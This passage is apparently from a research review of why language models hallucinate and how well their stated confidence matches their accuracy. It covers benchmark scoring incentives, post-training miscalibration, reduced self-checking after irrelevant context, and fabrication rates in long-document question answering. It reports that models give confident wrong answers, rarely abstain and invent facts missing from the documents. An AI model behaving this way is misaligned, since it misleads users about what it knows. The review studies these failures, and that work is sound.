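| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want each question in existing benchmarks to include the penalty for a wrong answer, a format they call an open rubric. No single confidence threshold for answering suits every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. With the penalty in the question, a model can guess when an error would do little harm and abstain when it would do more.

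Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how accuracy alone can mislead. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who adopted the safeguard would rank lower on accuracy.

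### Objections to the incentive argument

The arithmetic shows which behaviour the scores reward, but not how much overconfidence comes from developers pursuing those scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores guide the choice of data, model designs and training methods, which is plausible but hard to measure from outside. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of incentives more directly by giving models some reward during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that incentives can change the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that benchmark scores caused overconfidence in commercial models.

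*The Missing "I Don't Know"* accepts the incentive argument but expects less from new scoring rules. A new rule directly changes the training reward only if developers also train on the benchmark. Otherwise, models would still need post-training aimed at honesty.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation and blame the transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. They argue that a transformer has no basis for deciding when to abstain, because it must always produce another token and its probabilities reflect how well words fit together rather than whether a claim is true. Their remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it abstained with perfect precision.

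The need to produce tokens doesn't prevent abstention, because "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov grant that a model can learn to write it, but only as one more pattern of words. That matters little if the pattern appears mostly when the model would otherwise be wrong, and the training experiment suggests that rewards can bring this about to some extent. The success of an external checker also doesn't show that nothing else works. (The evidence for the checker comes from the pair's own earlier paper.)

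Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that language models can abstain when they are uncertain. But such a program is too limited to be a general assistant. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov may therefore be right that some errors will always remain, but that doesn't mean incentives can't reduce them.

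Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search would not eliminate the issue, because some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. When a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

### How post-training affects calibration

Base models are often well calibrated, and post-training tends to undo this. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on the MMLU exam questions. They measured confidence by the probability of each answer option. They also ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's, to test whether the format caused the miscalibration. The table gives the expected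 calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training accounts for 13.1 points of the average increase and the chat format for another 2.7. Average accuracy rose from about 68% to 73% over the same steps, even as calibration worsened. When asked directly for its confidence, in any of three ways, every post-trained model in the chat format still had a larger calibration error than its base version.

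Pretraining favours probabilities that match the text, but post-training often rewards only the answer, which can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these are the true chances. If it picks answers in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always picks A, it is right 60% of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Human preferences may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research in which reward models, the programs that score replies during post-training, gave higher scores to confident replies whether or not they were right.

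### More confidence in the assistant's answers

The same researchers tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They placed an answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. The six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. On MMLU, the average difference was 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The abstract's "up to 26%" is this last average. For individual models, the difference ranged from 1.5 to 46.1 points.

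GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have the opposite effect, because it would raise confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that models treat the fact that they gave an answer as evidence that it is correct.

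Their remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is that the answer is correct. This needs no retraining, and on MMLU it lowered the average calibration error by 9.8 to 26.1 points, depending on how the researchers asked.

Those gains probably overstate what a user would get. On MMLU the researchers asked about all four options in turn, so three quarters of the model's "own" answers were wrong, and it had not chosen most of them. In this test, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. The models were too confident overall. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the assistant's answers and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. A lower total is not evidence that the remedy makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

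### Why hard questions bring more overconfidence

Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. LifeEval, the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, varies difficulty by changing only the permitted margin of error. Official life tables give the true probability that a guess falls within that margin. When the margin narrowed from 20 years to one, confidence fell only about half as far as accuracy.

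Overconfidence must grow with difficulty whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose that

confidence = a + b × accuracy

Subtracting accuracy gives

overconfidence = a − (1 − b) × accuracy

Each point of lost accuracy lowers confidence by b points, so it adds 1 − b points of overconfidence. That is a full point if b is 0 and nothing if b is 1. A straight line through the averages for the one-year and 20-year margins gives b ≈ 0.56, so each lost point adds about 0.44 points of overconfidence. On that line, the models are overconfident when their accuracy is below about 66% and underconfident above that.

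Michael and colleagues estimated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 1 means that confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The table shows six of the eleven models, all from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Type | Average accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 3.1 | 0.05 |
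| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 6.3 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 8.5 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 14.2 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.7 | 1.00 |

Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, these models were almost equally accurate, and even the best possible guesses would have averaged only 56.8% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3 differed in how well their confidence responded to the margin, even though the question stated it.

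This effect can occur even when confidence isn't flat. People show it too, and Michael and colleagues favour the statistical explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Where a model usually fails, random errors in its confidence have more room to go up than down, and where it usually succeeds, the reverse is true. The choice of questions therefore affects how overconfident a model looks. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, the models tended to be overconfident. On science trivia and reading questions, which were much easier for them, all but Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident.

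Guessing lifespans is an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across five ordinary question sets. For three of four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, higher calibration error was very strongly correlated with lower accuracy. For the fourth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation between calibration error and accuracy was weaker, at −0.69. These correlations are rough because they are based on only five question sets.

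### Whether longer reasoning helps

Mei and colleagues tested whether more reasoning improves calibration in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, two models from early 2025, at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. The effect depended on whether the extra reasoning led to more right answers. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from the low to the high setting and calibration error fell by 5.5. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several unstated steps, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more. This makes sense because SimpleQA mostly tests whether a model knows isolated facts, such as a person's birthday, and a model that doesn't know such a fact can't work it out by reasoning.

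The researchers also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning setting. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from the low to the high setting. Longer reasoning had made the models more confident in answers that were still wrong. The researchers conclude in the abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but that is too broad, because calibration improved on average across all the questions.

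Michael and colleagues' 2026 study is more favourable to reasoning. On LifeEval, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. However, the study compared different models rather than different amounts of reasoning, and some of the chat models were smaller or older. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes a possible harm from the training itself, citing a result by Yin that links training on GSM8K to hallucination in tool use. It attributes this to rewarding models for producing numbers but not for declining to answer. Neither source shows whether longer reasoning would make a late-2026 model more or less overconfident.

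### Signals of error that stated confidence misses

Models may contain information about their likely errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, helped predict whether its answers were accurate. A researcher with access to those numbers can train a separate program to predict errors from them, but a user sees only the reply.

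Some of the experiments already described suggest the same from the models' behaviour. When GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 contradicts itself on a second attempt, the disagreement is a sign, missing from the first answer alone, that the answer may be wrong. In the ownership experiment, the six open models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when these appeared as the user's, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as their own. The models could evidently recognise some of these answers as doubtful.

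Mei and colleagues tried to bring out such doubts by giving a model's written reasoning to a fresh session of the same model to assess. Asking neutrally for a new confidence figure slightly increased the average calibration error. Asking the model to look for flaws generally reduced the error, most clearly on SimpleQA, but only DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini benefited. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers given 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

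A model does new computation when it checks its answer, so these experiments can't show whether the doubt was present when it first answered or arose only during the check. Studies of activations avoid this problem, but a signal that predicts errors may not influence what the model writes. When the doubt arose may not matter much to users, since a check that lowers confidence in wrong answers is useful either way.

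### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Even a very accurate model can be unreliable when it doesn't know the answer if it rarely abstains. The website Live in the Future reports test results from the company Artificial Analysis for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. On the knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, but a "hallucination rate" of 86%.

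The 57% and 86% figures can't both be shares of all the questions, because they add up to 143%. The website describes the 86% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 is wrong when a question goes beyond what it knows. If those questions are the 43% it did not get right, then it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. These figures are second-hand, and OpenAI has released several newer models since, so they don't establish a rate for late 2026.

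A model's ranking depends heavily on the scoring rule. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5.5 would score about 20 out of 100 on that reading. A hypothetical model that answered only 50% of questions correctly, but abstained on half of the remaining questions, would score 25.

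## How irrelevant context raises confidence and reduces checking

Irrelevant text can make a model reason less about a question and be more confident in its answer. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) measured both effects in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Irrelevant text shortened this reasoning, mainly because the models did less checking after reaching an answer. One model also rated identical reasoning more highly when irrelevant text was present.

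### The same problem in four settings

The researchers gave each model the same problems in four ways:

- alone;
- together with a second, independent problem in one message;
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, under the label "old data";
- as the second question in a conversation, after an unrelated problem and its answer.

The main test was IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The second column of the table shows each model's accuracy on the problems alone, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets. The other columns show the change in accuracy in each setting, in percentage points, with the change in reasoning length in brackets.

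| Model | Alone | Two problems together | After Shakespeare | After an earlier problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | −12.1 (−30%) | −6.7 (−43%) | −7.5 (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | −19.9 (−39%) | −5.7 (−32%) | −1.7 (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | −9.8 (−28%) | −9.8 (−51%) | −4.5 (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% (23,090) | −15.8 (−41%) | −2.5 (−14%) | −0.3 (−6%) |
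| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | −9.8 (−34%) | −4.0 (−21%) | −2.0 (+3%) |

Accuracy was lower than with the problem alone in all 15 comparisons, and reasoning was shorter in all but one. Giving two problems together caused the largest accuracy losses for most models, but this setting also gives the model more work, so it partly tests task complexity. The Shakespeare setting best isolates the effect of irrelevant text.

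Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy much. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, was for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level questions, when another question preceded the one under test. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. When text from Shakespeare preceded the same questions, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was 66% shorter and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points.

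Difficulty explains part of this variation. Rodionov and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b on 30 of the olympiad problems, giving each problem 50 times alone and 50 times after a passage of Shakespeare. Accuracy dropped mostly on the problems of medium and high difficulty. On an easy problem the first answer is usually right, so skipping the second and third checks has little effect on accuracy.

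Filler can affect models even when it is short or on the same subject as the problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer filler cut it by about half. Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b did about as badly when the filler was olympiad lemmas and their proofs as when it was Shakespeare. The lemmas were not chosen to help with the particular problems, so this result is little evidence about the effect of useful context. On 1,055 programming tasks, Shakespeare shortened the two models' reasoning by 24% and 33% but lowered their accuracy by only 2 points and 1 point.

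### Less checking after the first answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer early and spends most of its remaining tokens testing it. The researchers identified where Qwen3-32B first reached a candidate answer in its reasoning on MATH-500 problems. When Shakespeare text preceded the problem, the model used 12% fewer tokens to reach that answer, but the reasoning after it was 36% shorter. The filler didn't seem to confuse the model. In a few cases it mentioned *Coriolanus*, noted that the play was irrelevant and went back to the mathematics.

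This comparison leaves open whether the filler itself discouraged checking. The model might have taken a different route to its answer, one that seemed to need less checking. A resampling experiment separated the two possibilities:

1. The researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished and removed the last 64 tokens.
2. They placed the rest after the problem again, with no filler, 128 tokens of Shakespeare or 16,000 tokens of it.
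3. The model wrote the next 64 tokens, and they counted how often it ended its reasoning there and how often it used words that typically introduce a doubt or a check.

The table shows the share of cases in which the new 64 tokens contained the end of the reasoning or one of these words.

| Filler | End of the reasoning | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
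| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

One problem was to find how many divisors 196 has. Without filler, the model confirmed its answer of nine and then began another check, but with 16,000 tokens of filler, it stopped after confirming the answer. The reasoning up to that point was the same, so the filler must have caused the difference in the averages.

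The result is weaker in the two newer models tested this way. With reasoning first written after Shakespeare text, Qwen3.5-27B stopped reasoning in 3.1% of cases without filler and 11.0% with it. Gemma 4 31B stopped in 16.1% of cases either way. However, Gemma stopped in 32.9% of cases after an earlier conversation, so the effect seems to depend on both the kind of irrelevant context and the model.

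### More confidence in the same reasoning

The researchers used almost the same method to measure confidence. They cut off the last 64 tokens of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and inserted a request to rate the partial solution on a ten-step scale, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The table shows how often the model chose the top step, which stands for a probability of 90% to 100%.

| Setting in which the model wrote the reasoning | Rated without filler | Rated with 128 tokens of filler | Rated with 16,000 tokens of filler | Rated after an earlier conversation |
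|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After an earlier problem | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Each row compares ratings of identical reasoning. A passage of Shakespeare can't make a solution more likely to be right, so the filler raised confidence for no good reason.

That does not make the higher rating overconfident, because MATH-500 is easy for this model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-32B an accuracy of 97.2% on it in reasoning mode, without added filler, so "almost certain" is the right description of a typical answer. The model nearly always chose one of the top two steps, which allows a rough estimate of its average confidence. If the top step counts as 95% and the next one as 85%, average confidence in the first row rose from 91.2% to 94.0%. That is still below 97.2%, so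 by this estimate the filler made the model less underconfident.

Rodionov and colleagues did not measure calibration, and the accuracy of these solutions may differ somewhat from the published figure. The size of the effect also depends on the confidence scale. When they asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model usually chose 98 or 99, and 16,000 tokens of filler raised the share of 99s only from 85.9% to 90.4%. The increase was statistically reliable, but a move from 98 to 99 would hardly matter to a user.

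A more worrying result appears when the first two rows are compared. Without filler, the model gave the top rating to 62.0% of the reasoning it had written for the problem alone and to 41.2% of the reasoning it had written after Shakespeare, which contained less checking. With 16,000 tokens of filler, the difference shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0. If the lower ratings reflected the missing checks, the filler hid a useful warning. (The ratings were also close to the maximum by then, which leaves less room for a difference.)

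The same shift would do more harm on problems that a model often gets wrong. On the olympiad problems, irrelevant text from Shakespeare lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Irrelevant context would most plausibly produce confident errors by raising confidence while lowering accuracy, but Rodionov and colleagues measured confidence only on the easy problems.

### Attempts to restore the checking

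If missing checks cause the errors, forcing a check should help. The researchers took the complete reasoning that two models had written with Shakespeare's text earlier in the context and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." They then had the models continue, either with the Shakespeare text still in the context or with it removed. In a separate test, they used a long prompt instructing the models to make maximum effort from the start.

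| Setting (olympiad problems) | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| After Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Forced recheck, Shakespeare kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Forced recheck, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| After Shakespeare, maximum-effort prompt | 70.9% | 70.5% |

When Gemma checked its own reasoning, it recovered most of its lost accuracy if the filler was removed, but very little if the filler remained. The reasoning was the same in both cases, so the irrelevant text made the check less effective. For Qwen, the two versions differ by 0.8 points, or about three problems in 400, which is too few to support the same conclusion.

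The maximum-effort prompt did at least as well as a recheck with the filler in place, although it made Qwen's reasoning slightly shorter. It did not help gpt-oss-120b, whose accuracy with Shakespeare as the filler fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. The prompt made gpt-oss-120b write about 14% more both with and without filler, so Shakespeare still halved the length of its reasoning.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, restored the length of the reasoning better than its accuracy, and the model did not catch many more errors by writing more. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on ordinary reasoning examples, most of them with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text or conversation in front. They then tested it on MATH-500 with 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation. Before this training, the conversation shortened the model's reasoning from 2,671 tokens to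 1,611, and afterwards only from 2,869 to 2,606. But the loss in accuracy grew from 5.4 points to 6.3, with the trained model falling from 96.1% to 89.8%. With Shakespeare as the filler, the loss shrank slightly, from 3.1 points to 2.3.

Rodionov and colleagues do not explain the mechanism inside the model, but their results suggest that training plays a part. Olmo versions with reasoning training wrote less when irrelevant text came first, while a version without it wrote slightly more. In Qwen3.5-27B, irrelevant text shortened the output by 53% with the reasoning mode on and by 19% with it off. Models may learn when to check their work from short, clean problems and then misjudge when to check in long or cluttered contexts.

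*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small group of components, mostly in a model's middle and late layers, that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Changing just ten of them improved calibration considerably. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that models carry a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy, but that it is nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular). If stated confidence has its own controls, irrelevant text could raise it without changing the accuracy signal. This is a guess, but it would fit the Shakespeare results.

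### An empty turn in a conversation

Conversations contain many messages that add nothing relevant to the question, such as thanks and confirmations. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one such exchange makes a model more confident. They used four models from 2024, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

In one of the games, the model had to name a city from hints that arrived one at a time, for example that the city is inland and in Southeast Asia. The researchers recorded the model's confidence before and after a hint. They also replaced the hint with a placebo, which was a question about whether this was a valid hint, followed by the answer yes. The placebo contained no information about the city, so it gave the model no reason to become more confident.

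They used P(True) and a new measure called *P(Sufficient)*, for which they asked whether the information so far was enough to show that the answer was the only correct one. Bogor in Indonesia fits the hints above, but so do other cities. A model that guesses Bogor might be right, but P(Sufficient) should stay low until further hints rule out the others. The table shows average confidence in percent.

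| Model | P(True): before | After placebo | After real hint | P(Sufficient): before | After placebo | After real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.2 | 88.1 | 95.2 | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 41.4 | 20.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

The placebo raised P(True) by 11.8 points in the smaller Llama model, slightly more than a real hint did, and by 14.6 points in the larger Qwen model. It had no significant effect in the other two models. In a second game, a version of twenty questions, the placebo lowered P(True) by an average of 3.9 points across the four models, so an extra turn doesn't consistently raise confidence. The placebo may not be entirely neutral, since a model could take "yes" as a mild sign that it was on the right track.

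P(Sufficient) worked better than P(True). After the placebo, it fell sharply in three models and barely changed in the fourth. It was also closer to the models' actual accuracy. The models named the right city in only 13% to 19% of turns, and for Llama 3.1 70B the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 80.0 points with P(True) and 5.3 with P(Sufficient). But in Qwen2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) also fell after real hints, and in twenty questions the gap was slightly larger with P(Sufficient) than with P(True).

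### Confidence after a delay

A delay can weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can tell their own words from a user's. A model that confuses the two may treat its own guess as a fact the user supplied.

The researchers gave six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families pairs of words. The user supplied both words in half of the pairs, and the model made up the second word in the rest. The model then had to say where the second word came from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. When this question came right after each pair, the models were more confident in correct judgements than in wrong ones. In another experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the questions began, and the average difference in confidence between correct and wrong judgements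 was 0.001 points.

That average combines two small, opposite effects. Without feedback, the models were 0.06 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. When the researchers told them after each reply whether it was correct, the models were 0.06 points more confident when they were wrong.

Part of the explanation may be that the models were often guessing. After the delay, they identified 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. When a model is guessing, its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, although it could be lower for all of them. Guessing doesn't explain the results for Llama 3.3 70B. With feedback and ten pairs, it distinguished the two sources well, but the AUROC of its confidence was 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Much of that came from a difference in its confidence between the user's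 words and its own.

More word pairs filled the delay, rather than irrelevant text, so the models had more pairs to keep apart as well as more text to read. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length at their software's default setting. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would have dropped out of the context, and the model would have had no record of them.

### When measures of confidence disagree

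Whether a model's confidence rises during a conversation can depend on how researchers measure it. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, then told it to answer again briefly and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. The second message contained no new information. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points, because five right answers became wrong and no wrong answer became right. On average, the model's stated confidence fell by 10 points, while the token probability of its answer rose by 14 points and P(True) rose by less than one.

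Token probability probably rose because the first answer was now in the context, and a model easily repeats text it has just written. Stated confidence was too low from the start, at about 28% for answers that were right 59% of the time. A researcher who measured only token probability would conclude that the model had grown more confident, even though its stated confidence had fallen.

A fourth signal was also misleading. Tran trained a simple program to predict from the model's activations whether its first answers were correct, then applied it to the second answers. When both answers were wrong, the program's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.32 on questions it had not seen in training. The estimate seemed to depend on whether the model kept its answer rather than on whether the answer was correct. This gives some reason to doubt that a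 model's activations can be used to find errors that its stated confidence misses, at least when the program is trained only on first answers.

The exact pattern was specific to Qwen2.5-7B. In Microsoft's Phi-4, stated confidence rose after the repeated request, and in four other models the activation result did not hold up on new questions. Most of the analysis was also exploratory. Tran had registered a prediction that persuasion would raise stated confidence, but stated confidence fell by 17 points.

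A persuasive message changes accuracy as well as confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. The calibration error of its token probabilities rose from 6.4 to 26.4 points, and the model became markedly overconfident. It also changed many right answers to wrong ones, so this problem differs from filler raising confidence.

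The two studies of persuasion got opposite results on the calibration of stated confidence, even when both tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions from TriviaQA. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that persuasion raised the calibration error from 43.6 to 58.2 points. Tran found that it lowered the error from 49.7 to 37.5 points, although confidence remained about 30 points below accuracy. The studies used different persuasive messages and asked for confidence in different ways, and either could account for the difference.

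## What models do when the context lacks the answer or misleads

A search system usually returns passages on the right subject, whether or not they answer the question, so unhelpful ones are harder to recognise than Shakespeare placed before a mathematics problem. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context *sufficient* if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

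The definition doesn't require the text to be true, so that someone can apply it without knowing the right answer. This gives three cases to keep apart:

- The evidence is absent.
- The evidence is related but incomplete, such as the right statistic for the wrong year.
- The evidence is false. The context can then be sufficient and still lead to a wrong answer.

In the first two cases, a model should abstain unless it learned the answer in training. In the third, it can detect the problem only if the false passage conflicts with something else in the context or with what the model learned in training.

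### Fewer abstentions once documents arrive

Joren and colleagues first reported that models abstain less when they have documents. They gave models questions from three public datasets, with and without up to 6,000 tokens of retrieved text.

| Model | Abstention without documents | Abstention with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

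Some fall in abstention is expected when models are given documents, because many of the questions become answerable. But in Musique, a set of questions that each combine several facts, the documents were insufficient 55.4% of the time, and the models often answered those questions wrongly instead of abstaining. The size of the fall in abstention is uncertain, since GPT-4o hardly changed and Gemini's 100% probably reflects how it responded to the prompt more than what it knew.

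The models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the model could answer from its training, or the documents supplied the one fact it lacked. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency label with the model's confidence to predict which answers were wrong, which raised accuracy on answered questions by 2% to 10%.

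Newer models still answer too often when information is missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions missing necessary information. Extra training made models better at noticing the gap and at abstaining, but they still noticed it more often than they abstained. The test varied the questions rather than the documents supplied, so it doesn't show whether adding documents still makes current models less likely to abstain.

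### Fabrication at three context lengths

To measure fabrication, a researcher has to be sure that the documents lack the answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ensured this by filling a database with invented facts, then using templates to turn them into documents. Some questions asked about entities that appear in none of the documents, and others about details that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer to a question about a nonexistent entity is a fabrication, so a program can score it without a human or another model as judge.

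The study used 172 billion tokens and 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig tested all 35 on about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them also on 128,000, and 11 also on 200,000. The table gives fabrication rates for six models, and a dash means he did not test the model at that length. The last row is the average for the 11 models tested at every length, calculated from his figures.

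| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | – |
| Average of 11 models | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

Roig reports that the lowest rate was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, nearly tripled at 128,000 and exceeded 10% for every model at 200,000. This is accurate, but it makes the rise look steeper than it was for any one group of models, because the 1.19% is from GLM 4.5, which has no result at 200,000 tokens. Among the 11 models with results at all three lengths, the lowest rate rose from 7.04% to 7.99% and then to 10.25%.

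The effect of length also varied between models. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 had the same fabrication rate at first, but by 200,000 tokens one's had risen by about 3 points and the other's by more than 62. Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, though several were weak models that also got worse at finding real facts. For the 11 models, most of the average increase came after 128,000 tokens. A user who tested GLM 4.7 only up to that length would have concluded that it fabricated less with longer inputs.

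Longer inputs in this study contain more documents, and so more records that resemble the one in the question, which means the results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of more distractors. The study's only author, Roig, works at an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, and nobody has replicated the results with another method. Roig did not test commercial models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The table shows each model's best rate across four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, so results in ordinary use would often be somewhat worse.

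Roig also did not measure the models' confidence. A model might have made up a specific answer but, if asked, given it only a 30% chance of being right.

### Finding facts and not inventing them

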